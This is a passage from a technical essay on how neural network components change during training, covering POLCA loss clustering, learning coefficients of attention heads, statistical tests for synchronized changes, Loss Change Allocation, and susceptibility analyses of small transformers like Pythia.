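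That experiment trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million weights for 10,000 steps to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but did not separate those that required a carry from those that didn't. In the best cluster, only 51.4% of the digits involved a carry. In the best POLCA cluster, 97.3% did, and that cluster held about 74% of the carries that the algorithm assigned to a cluster.

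Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted clusters with hidden breakthroughs. These are clusters whose curves accelerate most sharply, on average, after about step 1,000, when the average loss flattens.

| What the clustering used | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss of each token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss divided among 50 individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
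| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with the checkpoints shuffled when choosing directions | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The comparison with ordinary loss somewhat favors POLCA, because POLCA produces a set of clusters for each of up to 50 directions and the table gives the best of them. Having more chances to find a good set can't fully explain its better result, since dividing the loss among 50 individual weights gives a similar number of chances and does worse. But POLCA finds carrying almost as well with random directions as with the chosen ones.

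The count of hidden breakthroughs depends much more on the directions, falling from 35.5% to 3.1% when they are chosen at random. One explanation is that a random direction mixes many separate changes, which then merge into a smooth curve. Another is that choosing steep directions favours those in which the loss changes abruptly. The comparison doesn't show which is right. Also, under the definition used, every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, however slight the acceleration is, so some of the 35.5% may be small late bends and not breakthroughs in any strong sense.

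In their second experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with about 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. They calculated 30 directions and kept 26, of which 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Several clusters had sudden changes along one direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly. When the researchers clustered the ordinary loss instead, they found sudden changes only very early in training.

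The Wikipedia model also shows cancellation. Along one direction, the loss for one group of noun phrases tended to rise when the loss for another fell. One group contained phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar-looking phrases that do not, such as items in a list. The falls were generally larger than the rises, so they only partly cancelled out.

These results are good evidence that a smooth loss curve can hide several changes that happen at different times. They are weaker evidence that the changes happen in different components, because a direction in POLCA can involve weights from every layer, and changes along two directions may take place in the same heads. A fall in loss along one direction can also offset a rise along another, so a sudden change in the curve for one direction need not involve a sudden change in any prediction.

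Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that one of their directions may combine several concepts, and they consider the best choice of directions an open question. They tested only small models. For larger ones, calculating the steepest directions and saving checkpoints at such short intervals would take a lot of compute and storage.

### When the coefficients of parts add up

The ordinary loss is an exact average of the losses on individual tokens. The LLC has no such simple relation to the coefficients of the heads, so calling the whole-network curve a sum of its parts is only an approximation. It is exact if the loss splits into separate terms for separate weights:

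*K*(*u*, *v*) = *K*₁(*u*) + *K*₂(*v*).

The coefficient of the whole is then the sum of the coefficients of the parts. Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, states this rule in a 2009 textbook that Wang and colleagues cite. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives a short proof. It uses the integral of e^(−*NK*) over the weights near the solution, which shrinks like *N*^(−λ) as *N* grows, apart from a logarithmic factor. If *K* is a sum of separate terms, e^(−*NK*) is a product, so the integral is a product too. Multiplying *N*^(−λ₁) by *N*^(−λ₂) gives *N*^(−(λ₁+λ₂)).

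*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a network that meets this condition. The network has two modules that read different inputs, produce different outputs and have no connections between them. The heads of a transformer all write to the same residual stream, so they are not separate in this way.

Three simple losses show what can happen when components do or don't interact. Let *u* be the change in one component's weight and *v* the change in another's, so that the checkpoint is at the origin. Holding one change at zero gives the coefficient of the other component.

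For *u*² + *v*², each component alone has a coefficient of 1/2. The terms are separate, so the whole has a coefficient of 1.

For (*u* + *v*)², holding either weight at zero leaves the square of the other, so each component again has a coefficient of 1/2. The whole also has a coefficient of only 1/2, because changes in the two weights can cancel.

For *u*²*v*², holding *v* at zero makes the loss zero whatever *u* is, so each component alone has a coefficient of 0. When both can move, the loss is below ε wherever |*uv*| is below √ε. This region is a cross along the two axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, its area is

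4√ε [1 + ½ ln(1/ε)].

Apart from the logarithm, this shrinks like ε^(1/2), so the whole has a coefficient of 1/2.

To connect these losses with ablation, let *a* and *b* be the amounts the two components contribute, each equal to 1 at the checkpoint. Then *u* is *a* − 1 and *v* is *b* − 1, and removing a component sets its amount to zero. The last loss is the squared error of the output *a* + *b* − *ab*, which Ji and colleagues use as an example of backup.

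| Loss | What the components do | Coefficients of the parts | Coefficient of the whole | Loss after removing one | Loss after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² + *v*² | Supply two separate outputs | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (*u* + *v*)² | Add to the same output | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| *u*²*v*² | Back each other up | 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

If the value for the whole is smaller than the sum of the values for its parts, this suggests dependence, meaning that the right setting for one component depends on the setting of the other. A larger value suggests redundancy, meaning that either component can do the job, so each seems unnecessary while the other is in place. Ablation distinguishes these cases less clearly, because in both, removing the two components together does more damage than the separate removals would suggest.

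Components can interact even when the gap is zero, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel. The loss (*u* + *v*)² + *w*²*x*² has a coefficient of 1, and the coefficients of its four parts also sum to 1, even though *u* depends on *v* and *w* backs up *x*. Measuring pairs of components would reveal both relationships.

Like ablation results, these gaps describe the network only at one checkpoint. But if a gap appeared at a particular point in training, it would suggest when the components began to interact. A researcher could then test whether blocking one affected the other.

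*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes making coefficients add up, even when one module feeds another, by measuring the first module with an extra penalty for changing what it passes on. For an induction circuit, this would mean penalizing any change in what the previous-token head records. The paper treats the resulting sum as exact when the weights connecting the modules stay fixed. But the penalty also penalizes changes that the second module could have compensated for, so the sum is better understood as an upper limit. For example, the method gives 1 for (*u* + *v*)² when *u* is passed on to the module that contains *v*, but the true coefficient is 1/2.

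### Why the gap is hard to measure

For a real model, a researcher has only estimates. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values, but a gap is a difference between values. If the true whole were 6% below the sum of its parts, an upward bias of about 6% in the whole-network estimate could hide the gap. Random errors in the estimates for individual heads may partly average out, but a shared bias does not. The whole network and a single head may also need different sampler settings, as they did in Pythia-1B, which alone could create a gap.

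The estimator can shrink the gap even without any noise. The settings that Wang and colleagues used, with *nβ* at 30 and localization at 200, give these values for the three simple losses:

| Loss | True whole | True sum of parts | Estimated whole | Estimated sum of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² + *v*² | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| (*u* + *v*)² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| *u*²*v*² | 1/2 | 0 | Less than 0.001 | 0 |

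For (*u* + *v*)², the true value for the whole is 50% below the sum of its parts, but the estimate is only 19% below. For *u*²*v*², the estimated gap is almost zero because the sampler stays so close to the checkpoint that it rarely moves both weights far enough for their interaction to affect the estimate. Steeper losses would give larger gaps at the same settings. But a small measured gap can mean either that the components barely interact or that the sampler did not move far enough to detect the interaction.

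Ji and colleagues prove that if the loss is exactly quadratic, the estimate for a group cannot exceed the sum of the estimates for its members. A method that relies on a quadratic approximation can therefore detect dependence but not the kind of redundancy in *u*²*v*², a loss that the approximation treats as completely flat.

Ji and colleagues compared a joint estimate for the eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B with separate estimates for each head. The joint estimate was 5.8% below the sum of the separate ones, but removing all eight heads together did far more damage than the sum of the single removals. These two results resemble (*u* + *v*)², in which components add to the same output. However, the lower joint estimate is weak evidence against backup, because the loss is close to quadratic in the region they study, and a quadratic loss could not have produced a joint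 estimate above the sum.

They also followed these heads through training. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed effect of removing each head alone, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together. So even a complete set of single-head curves can give almost no information about when the group as a whole becomes important.

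Measuring components in pairs helped a little. For 43 pairs of components in Pythia-1B's bracket-matching circuit, Ji and colleagues calculated how much changing one component alters the model's response to the other. Over training, this quantity correlated with the part of the pair's ablation effect that the components' separate contributions don't explain, at about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for 43 other pairs.

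Ablation can reveal redundancy more directly, without estimating the LLC. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied the heads that the language model GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The intact model favoured the right name by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three main heads for this task lowered the margin by only 0.28, because backup heads took over. Removing all eleven main and backup heads together lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects, 0.67.

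Removing a random group of eleven heads together did about as much damage as the sum of removing each one separately. The extra damage therefore came from how these particular heads work together, not from the number removed. A comparison of learning coefficients needs the same kind of control, since a gap between a circuit and its parts means little if random groups of heads have gaps just as large.

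## Testing whether components change at the same time

Detecting a gap between a whole network's coefficient and the sum of its parts takes accurate values. Testing for synchrony takes only dates, which can be right even when every estimate is somewhat too high or too low. The test has four steps:

1. Choose one kind of event, such as the steepest change or a turning point, and find it in each component's curve.
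2. Date the event, with an error range.
3. Choose a null model to predict how close the dates would be if the components changed independently.
4. Compare the actual dates with the prediction.

### Dating a change

The date depends on which event one chooses. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by its start, using a formula from earlier research. For a curve *f*, they find the step *t* at which this quantity is greatest:

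[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)].

This is the change over the next Δ steps minus the change over the previous Δ steps, so it is largest where the curve accelerates most. On a logistic curve with a small Δ, that point comes about 1.32*s* before the steepest point, where *s* again measures how gradual the change is.

Suppose two heads both change fastest at step 10,000, but *s* is 500 for one and 2,000 for the other. They change at the same time if we date each change by its steepest point, but nearly 2,000 steps apart if we date it by its start, which is at about step 9,340 for the first head and 7,370 for the second. Both definitions are valid, but a researcher who tries both and reports the closer match will overestimate how synchronized the changes are.

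The choice of time scale can also affect when a change appears to happen. Hoogland and colleagues measure slopes against the logarithm of training time because the LLC, like the loss, changes less as training goes on. A change reaches its steepest point later on this scale than on a linear one. For example, a change centred on step 8,000 with *s* = 2,000 is steepest at about step 8,900 on the logarithmic scale, which moves it from LM3 to LM4.

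The error range should cover checkpoint spacing, the sampler settings and noise in the estimates. Noise is easy to underestimate when every checkpoint uses the same random numbers and batches, as in Hoogland and colleagues' work. This makes the LLC curve smoother, but the checkpoints share some of the same error, so a smooth curve can still be imprecise. Repeating the whole curve with new random numbers shows how much the event's estimated timing varies.

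Even a nearly straight curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so researchers should decide how large a change must be to count as an event before they look at when the changes happened.

### How many heads would change together by chance

Suppose each of the 16 heads in the small language model has one event, and the events fall independently and uniformly over the 50,000 training steps. LM4 lasts 8,500 steps, or 17% of training, so it would contain 2.7 events on average. The chance that it contains six or more is

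Σ (16 choose *k*) × 0.17^*k* × 0.83^(16−*k*), for *k* from 6 to 16,

which is about 4%. Six heads changing in LM4 would therefore be some evidence of synchrony, though not overwhelming.

However, networks tend to change more early in training, so a null model that spreads events evenly over steps may be a poor one. An alternative spreads them evenly over the logarithm of time, starting at step 100. On this scale, LM4 takes up ln(17,000/8,500)/ln(50,000/100), or 11% of training, and would contain 1.8 events on average. Applying both null models to LM2 as well shows how much the choice matters.

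| Stage | Clock | Share of training | Average number of heads | Chance of 5 or more | Chance of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM2 | Steps | 11% | 1.8 | 3% | 0.6% |
| LM2 | Logarithmic | 32% | 5.1 | 61% | 40% |
| LM4 | Steps | 17% | 2.7 | 12% | 4% |
| LM4 | Logarithmic | 11% | 1.8 | 3% | 0.6% |

Five heads changing in LM2 would be surprising on the step clock but ordinary on the logarithmic one. The reverse is true for LM4. Starting the logarithmic clock at step 10 instead of step 100 also lowers the average number of events in LM4, to 1.3.

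These calculations also assume that the researcher chose the window without looking at the heads. If someone instead searches the whole run for the 8,500 steps with the most head changes, the chance of finding six or more in that window is over 50%, even if all 16 heads change independently and at uniformly random times. Stage boundaries taken from the LLC curve have a milder version of this problem, because the heads contribute to that curve. Taking the boundaries from a different training run would avoid it.

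Other runs can also provide a better null model. Suppose a researcher trains the model several times and records when a previous-token head and an induction head form in each run. The null model pairs the previous-token head's formation time from one run with the induction head's from another. This preserves the usual timing of each type of head but removes any connection within a run. If the gap between the two times is typically smaller for heads from the same run than for heads from different runs, something is shifting both times in the same direction.

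This test requires more runs than most studies have. With four runs, there are 24 ways to pair the dates, so even the best possible result would occur by chance one time in 24, or about 4%. With five runs, the chance falls to one in 120.

The method also fails to detect synchrony when the timing is the same in every run. If both heads always change near step 10,000, the gap between their changes is just as small when the two steps come from different runs, so the test finds no evidence of synchrony. The heads might be tightly coupled, or the learning-rate schedule might determine when both change. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing something about the training.

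### Loss Change Allocation

An early direct test of synchrony came from Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, which introduced a method called Loss Change Allocation. The method divides each change in the loss among the network's weights. At training step *t*, weight *i* receives

*A*(*t*, *i*) = (slope of the loss along weight *i*) × (distance that weight *i* moved).

A negative value means that the weight's movement lowered the loss. Summing the values over a layer's weights gives the layer's share of the change in loss, and tracking that share through training gives a learning curve for each layer. The weights move in response to one batch, but the method calculates the slope on the whole training set, so it measures how much each movement helped on all the data.

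Multiplying the slope at the start of a step by the distance moved can give a very inaccurate estimate of the change in loss, because the slope changes as the weights move. In one of the smallest networks, this method overstated the total fall in loss by 171%. Lan and colleagues instead averaged the slopes at the start, middle and end of each step, counting the middle one four times, which reduced the error to about 0.001%.

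The study used four image-recognition networks. Two learned to recognize handwritten digits: a simple three-layer network and LeNet, an early design that scans images with small filters. The other two, AllCNN and ResNet-20, learned to sort small photographs into ten categories. Learning was very noisy in all four. On a typical step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that affected the loss changed in a way that reduced it.

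To test whether layers learn at the same time, Lan and colleagues looked for "moments of learning", steps on which a layer lowered the loss more than on the step before or after. For each of the ten digits, they took each layer's 20 largest moments. In the three-layer network, all three layers shared 9.4 of these moments on average. When they randomly shifted each layer's moments by up to two steps in either direction, the average fell to 0.4.

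Most of that 0.4 comes from shifts that preserve the real agreement. There are five possible shifts, so all three layers move by the same amount one time in 25, which contributes 9.4/25, or about 0.38. The layers' moments clearly coincide far more often than they would by chance.

Agreement was weaker in ResNet-20, which has many more layers. Over the first 400 steps, each category had an average of 5.8 steps on which at least half of the layers had one of their largest moments.

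Unlike changes to most other layers, changes to the last layer of ResNet-20 raised the loss over the whole of training. The same was true of the first layer, and this happened consistently over ten runs. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer lagged slightly behind the rest. The best values for its weights moved as the other layers changed, and it may have responded too late.

One experiment changed the last layer's momentum, which determines how much each update depends on earlier batches. With the usual setting of 0.9, an update uses information that is nine steps old on average. As this delay was reduced from nine steps to zero, the last layer went steadily from raising the loss to lowering it. Neighbouring layers then lowered the loss less, and some began to raise it.

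This is evidence of a lag, but newer information might help the last layer even if it had never lagged. The result is better evidence that the layers are coupled, because changing how one layer learned altered how much its neighbours contributed. The effect did not appear in either digit-recognition network, where every layer lowered the loss.

### Why matching steps do not establish a stage

The layers most likely share these moments because they all learn from the same batch. If a batch contains especially useful examples of the digit 4, it can improve every layer's handling of 4s on that step, so the layers can peak together without influencing each other. Lan and colleagues did not test this explanation. A further experiment could test it by updating each layer with a different batch and checking whether the shared moments disappear.

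Differences between batches mostly average out over a stage. The small language model trains on 100 texts per step. If 10% of its training texts were code and the data were well shuffled, the share of code in a single batch would typically differ from 10% by about 3 percentage points. The share across 1,000 steps would typically differ by about 0.1 percentage points.

Two layers could therefore share many moments of learning even if one did most of its learning thousands of steps before the other. Shifting the layers by two steps would not reveal this, because it barely changes the overall shape of their curves. Testing for synchrony within a stage like LM4 requires a coarser comparison. A researcher could add up each layer's contribution over blocks of several hundred steps, then compare the agreement between layers before and after shifting them by several thousand steps.

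Lan and colleagues left transformers to future work. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) applied Lan's method to transformers that translate between English and German. To save computation, they calculated slopes on sampled batches instead of the whole training set. In a check on 10,000 sentences, this approximation ranked the parts of the model in nearly the same order as the exact method did.

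They found that later layers generally contributed more per weight than earlier ones throughout training. But they did not test whether layers changed together, and they averaged the contributions over every 15 steps, which would hide most moments like those Lan and colleagues counted.

Later research has divided the loss in other ways. Kangaslahti and colleagues based POLCA on Loss Change Allocation but track directions instead of layers. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) studies language models with 14 million to 472 million weights and divides each improvement according to the size of the update, the size of the gradient, and how well the two align. Neither study repeats the synchrony test on the layers of a transformer.

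### Staggered changes in small transformers

Researchers have used other methods to find when changes occur in several small transformers, and the changes often come one after another. In the small language model, for example, the two induction heads form several thousand steps apart.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer on linear regression. The model sees up to eight noisy examples of a hidden linear rule and has to predict the next value. It has two layers and about 52,000 weights, and they trained it for 500,000 steps. They used its LLC curve to divide training into five stages, LR1 to LR5. The LLC falls during LR3 (steps 40,000 to 126,000) and LR4 (steps 126,000 to 320,000).

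Much of this fall may come from weights that collapse toward zero. A layer-normalization module before each part of the model rescales the 64 numbers in the residual stream and multiplies each by a learned weight. During LR3 and LR4, many of these weights fall to about zero in the last of these modules, just before the output. The output weights also collapse, so the model's prediction comes to depend on only a few of the 64 numbers. In LR4 the collapse spreads to earlier modules, especially the one before the first attention layer.

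The collapse could be a chain that starts at the output. Once the output no longer depends on most of the numbers, training puts less pressure on earlier layers to keep them accurate. But dating the changes by when they start reverses the order. The weights in the earlier modules begin to change halfway through LR2, whereas those at the output begin to collapse only toward the end of that stage. A chain starting at the output would not explain the earlier changes.

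Even the parts of one attention head can change at different times, as they do in the transformer that Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*. The model has one layer with two heads and sorts lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. In each head, one set of weights determines which numbers the head attends to, and another determines what it copies to the output.

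The model learns to sort within a few hundred steps, and at first both heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they divide the numbers between them. According to *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, an earlier post on the same research, this specialization begins around step 1,000, as the LLC starts to fall. The attention patterns change only slightly at that point and settle into clear regions long after the LLC has levelled off.

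Variations on the model help to show whether the fall in the LLC and the specialization of the heads are related. Without layer normalization, the model learned much more slowly and the LLC did not peak until step 27,000, but the heads still specialized as the LLC fell. Since both changes were delayed together, from step 1,000 to step 27,000, they are unlikely to coincide by chance.

But specialization does not explain the whole fall in the LLC. The LLC also fell slightly around step 1,000 in a one-head model, which has no other head to divide the numbers with. When the researchers added noise to the training data, the heads took on opposing roles around step 2,400, but the LLC did not fall. Around step 5,900 in a three-head model, one head switched from copying numbers to suppressing them, again without a visible change in the LLC.

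Urdshals and Urdshals chose this model's stage boundaries partly by looking at the heads, so some of the agreement between the boundaries and the changes in the heads comes from that choice. They note that they would not have found a separate stage in which the heads overlap if they had used only the high and low points of their measures, as they understand Hoogland and colleagues to have done.

In the small language model, the heads of the induction circuit begin to compose in stage LM2, but the induction heads' attention pattern appears only in LM4. Hoogland and colleagues report that the composition comes before any measurable change in the circuit's outputs or attention patterns, although some first-layer heads already attend slightly more to the previous token in LM2. If a researcher dated one head by its weights and another by its attention, this delay could be mistaken for a difference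 in when the two heads changed.

Other studies also find that layers learn at different times, but they do not agree on the order.

- *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (2025) derives a mathematical model in which two attention layers learn one after the other. It finds a similar sequence in a small transformer trained on real data, and cites earlier evidence that layers closer to the input settle sooner.
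- *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compares the attention weights of Pythia-1.4B with a prediction of what they should learn early in training. The weights in layer 2 match the prediction later than those in layers 13 and 24, and the heads in layer 13 become different from one another soonest.
- *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) finds that attention can learn later than the output layer.

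At least one study seems to find that layers change at the same time. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracks the size and spread of the attention weights in a 12-layer language model. Both measures are nearly identical across layers until about step 4,000 and diverge between steps 4,000 and 6,000, around the time the model's scores on grammar tests change. This is suggestive, but layers that start out alike and grow at different steady rates would also separate gradually, even if nothing special happened at step 4,000. Finding when each layer changes fastest would be a better test.

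### Outside causes of synchrony

Even if components change closer together in time than a null model predicts, something external, such as the learning-rate schedule, may be the cause. Many schedules raise the learning rate from near zero at the start of training (warm-up) and lower it later (decay).

Warm-up alone can make changes look closer together on a logarithmic time scale. Suppose one component changes after 500 steps at the full learning rate, and another after 1,000. If the learning rate rises steadily from zero over *W* steps, the first *t* steps of warm-up are equivalent to *t*²/(2*W*) steps at the full rate. With a warm-up of 2,000 steps, the components change at steps 1,414 and 2,000. The second change comes 1.4 times as late as the first instead of twice as late, which halves the gap on the logarithmic scale. Researchers using a null model based on runs without warm-up would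 mistake this smaller gap for synchrony.

Learning rate decay can also affect many components. At a high learning rate, the weights keep jumping around good values. When the rate falls, they can all settle at about the same time, which may lower the loss and change other measures throughout the network.

Neither effect can explain synchrony in the small language model, which trained without a schedule. Lan and colleagues also left out learning-rate decay. In the regression transformer, however, the learning rate rises for the first 250,000 steps, through all of LR3 and more than half of LR4, and then falls.

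Hoogland and colleagues trained the regression model five times and found stages LR1 to LR5 every time, with little variation. The stages are therefore repeatable, but all five runs used the same schedule, which could itself make the timing repeatable. Moving the schedule's peak earlier, to step 100,000, would help test this. If the weights also collapsed earlier, the schedule would be at least partly responsible for the timing of the collapse.

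Data order raises a similar problem, because every component is trained on the same texts at the same step. If the data are well shuffled, order should have little effect on changes that take thousands of steps. It matters more if the data come in blocks, such as a long run of code followed by a long run of news, because several heads might then change together in response to the new material.

The repeated runs of the small language model cannot separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order. Hoogland and colleagues changed both together in their five runs, and Wang and colleagues did the same in the three extra runs of their embryology study. If two heads change earlier in one of these runs, either difference could be the reason. To tell them apart, researchers would need runs that change only one of the two.

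| Possible cause | Control run | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | Keep the rate constant, or move its peak | The changes shift with the schedule |
| Data order | Keep the starting weights and reorder the data | The changes shift together |
| Starting weights | Keep the data order and change the starting weights | The changes shift together |
| Data from a single batch | Update each layer with a different batch | Agreement on single steps disappears |

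Each control needs several runs, because the dates of the changes vary somewhat even when nothing important differs between runs. Graphics processors can also add small differences between runs with identical settings, so a researcher should first repeat one run with the same settings to see how much the dates vary.

Reordering the data does not change how often each pattern appears in it. Two heads could still develop together because the patterns they learn are about equally common or tend to occur in the same texts. To test for this, a researcher has to change the content of the data, for example by making the first head's patterns rarer while leaving the second's alone. If this delays only the first head, its timing depends on its own patterns, and the two heads probably developed together because of the data. If it delays both, the second head may depend on the first.

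## Looking for change that all heads share

A single influence might act on all of a network's heads even if they change at different times, much as a general factor is supposed to act on every mental ability. If training reorganized the network as a whole, the separate histories of its heads should contain a shared component.

Looking for a change that all heads share requires more than a single curve per head. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measurement called susceptibility, which gives each head thousands of values at a single checkpoint, and applied it to the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues.

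### How a head responds to a change in the data

Suppose the training data *q* become slightly more like some other data *q*′, such as computer code, so that the mixture is (1 − *h*)*q* + *hq*′ for a small *h*. A head's susceptibility is the rate at which a measurement of that head changes as *h* rises from zero:

χ = (1/*nβ*) × d⟨φ⟩/d*h*, at *h* = 0.

Here φ is the rise in loss when only the head's weights move away from the checkpoint, and ⟨φ⟩ is its average over the sampler's draws. Multiplying ⟨φ⟩ by *nβ* gives the head's refined learning coefficient, so the susceptibility is closely related to how fast that coefficient would change as the data shift.

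Nobody has to run the sampler on the new mixture, because the derivative equals a covariance under the original data:

χ = −Cov(φ, *L*′ − *L*),

where *L* is the loss on the original data and *L*′ the loss on the new data. Adding some of the new data makes the sampler avoid settings that do badly on it. If those settings also have a high φ, the average of φ falls. Replacing *L*′ with the loss on one token in its context gives the head's susceptibility to that token.

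A negative value means disturbances to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token harder to predict, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive value means those disturbances tend to make the token easier to predict, so the head probably works against predicting it. Baker and colleagues call the first case expression and the second suppression.

Head 0:1, for example, has a susceptibility to code from GitHub of between −0.05 and −0.06, while that of head 0:0 is between 0.01 and 0.02. To find out why, Baker and colleagues measured both heads on about 163,000 tokens of code. The space token contributed far more to the negative total than any other. Its average susceptibility was −1.89 for head 0:1 and −1.49 for head 0:0, so both heads help to predict spaces, and 0:1 does so more strongly. Over the roughly 43,000 spaces in the sample, this difference adds up to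 about 17,000. The two heads' negative totals differed by 60,000, so spaces explain part of the gap, but other tokens account for most of it.

In the cases that Baker and colleagues compared, a head's susceptibility to a token had almost no correlation with the effect of ablating that head on the same token. Susceptibility may therefore reveal things that ablation misses, but ablation can't confirm susceptibility results for individual tokens.

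### One large component and several small ones

Baker and colleagues put the susceptibilities in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, and rescaled the columns to have equal variance. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of heads that accounts for the most variance, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

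They did this separately for each layer at the end of training. They also analyzed the heads' trajectories, using each head's susceptibility to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints. In the embryology paper, Wang and colleagues analyzed individual tokens with all 16 heads together.

| Analysis | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, first-layer heads | 95.34% | 1.83% | 0.73% |
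| Tokens, second-layer heads | 99.14% | 0.39% | 0.11% |
| Tokens, all heads | 95.19% | 2.62% | 0.58% |
| Trajectories, all heads | 85.78% | 10.76% | 1.63% |

In every analysis, the first component is spread fairly evenly over the heads. In the token analyses, it is positive for word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, and negative for spaces and the beginnings of words. Baker and colleagues think the component reflects the model learning where words begin and end.

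The smaller components separate heads by function. In the trajectory analysis, the second component picks out the second-layer multigram heads, 1:0 to 1:5, and gives head 0:1 the opposite sign. The third picks out the induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7. Baker and colleagues include head 1:5 with them in a figure caption but not in their description of the results.

In the token analysis, the second component separates the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads in their layers. The circuit's heads are the two previous-token heads and the current-token head in the first layer, and the two induction heads in the second. The same separation appeared in all four training runs. The third component is related to brackets, and the heads that stand out on it include 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, which all help match brackets.

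This is good evidence that the heads of the induction circuit respond alike to certain tokens, but weaker evidence that the circuit responds as a unit, because Wang and colleagues analyzed the layers separately and found each half of the circuit in its own table. When they combined the layers, the second component mostly separated one layer from the other, although the circuit's heads still stood out within each layer.

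The second component's opposite signs do not by themselves show that the other heads suppress repeated sequences. Principal components must be perpendicular to each other, so if the first is even across the heads, the second has to be positive for some heads and negative for others. Baker and colleagues have separate evidence of suppression, since the second-layer multigram heads have higher susceptibilities on repeated sequences than on tokens in general.

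### What an even first component could mean

A first component that covers 95% of the variance sounds like strong evidence for a single organization. But it is mainly another way of describing high correlations. If every pair of *H* heads has a correlation of ρ, the first component is exactly even, and its share of the variance is

[1 + (*H* − 1)ρ]/*H*.

With eight heads, a share of 95.34% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, and for the trajectories of all 16 heads, a share of 85.78% corresponds to about 0.85. These high correlations need an explanation.

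Part of the answer may be how Baker and colleagues calculate susceptibility. Let δ be the change in a token's loss minus the change in the average loss. Their estimate for one head then simplifies to

χ̂ = −⟨φδ⟩(head) + ⟨φ⟩(head) × ⟨δ⟩(all).

The averages marked "head" use draws in which only that head's weights move, and the one marked "all" uses draws in which every weight moves. So ⟨δ⟩(all) is the same number for every head. If it varies a lot from token to token, the heads' susceptibilities will rise and fall together even if the heads respond differently. A simple check would be to compute every average from each head's own draws and see how much the first component shrinks.

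Some tokens may also be easy to disturb, whichever weights change. Measuring random groups of weights, each the size of a head, would test this. If the random groups had the same first component as the heads, that component would be little evidence of a change specific to heads.

The change shared by the heads could instead come from the data. All the heads learn from the same text, which a program called a tokenizer divides into tokens, leaving many spaces as separate tokens. If the data is the cause, training with a different tokenizer should change the shared component in all the heads, and holding back one head should leave that component largely intact in the others.

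If the shared component reflects coupling between heads, holding back one head during training should change how the others respond. Even then, a separate general factor might not exist, because in the mutualism model, abilities that help each other produce the same statistical pattern without one.

Another problem with the trajectory analysis is that any trend over training will make the heads correlate, just as age made classification scores correlate with shoe size. Eleven of the 29 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps and only four from LM4, which adds to the problem by giving a lot of weight to the period when the heads are most alike.

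The choice of data matters too. The heads barely differed in their susceptibility to ordinary web pages, which make up about 18% of the Pile. Shifting the training data toward text it already resembles reveals little about how heads differ.

Wang and colleagues found that the first component's share fell from 98.81% at step 900 to 95.19% at the end of training. This counts against the idea that the component is an organization built up by training. The heads have most in common when they have barely begun to specialize, whereas Piaget expected a structured whole to emerge by the end of a stage.

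### Removing the shared part in larger models

Ji and colleagues faced a similar problem in Pythia-1B. The Fisher traces of its 144 components had very similar histories, with a median rank correlation of 0.91 between pairs. The histories of their ablation effects were much less alike, with a median correlation of 0.47.

To separate the shared trend from each component's own changes, Ji and colleagues measured changes from one checkpoint to the next and removed the part that the model's loss, weight size and training step could explain. They then compared each component's measurements with its own ablation effect and with the median ablation effect across all components.

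| Measurement | Correlation with own ablation effect | Correlation with the median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of directions that matter, at a high *nβ* | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

A researcher using only the Fisher trace could conclude that the whole model changes together. The other two measurements, taken from the same checkpoints, mostly track individual components. Any claim about shared change should therefore use more than one kind of measurement.

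Ji and colleagues also found a likely source for some of the shared trend. The Fisher traces fall for most of training and rise again late. Using their hybrid networks, they attributed the late rise to changes in the components' inputs, while the components' own weights had a slight opposite effect. Changes in early layers can evidently reach many later components through the residual stream and make them all appear to change at once.

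Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. They removed the part shared across heads by subtracting each token's average over the heads. A clustering algorithm then found 510 groups of tokens. For example, it separated asterisks that mean multiplication from those that mark italics, and grouped different letters used as variable names.

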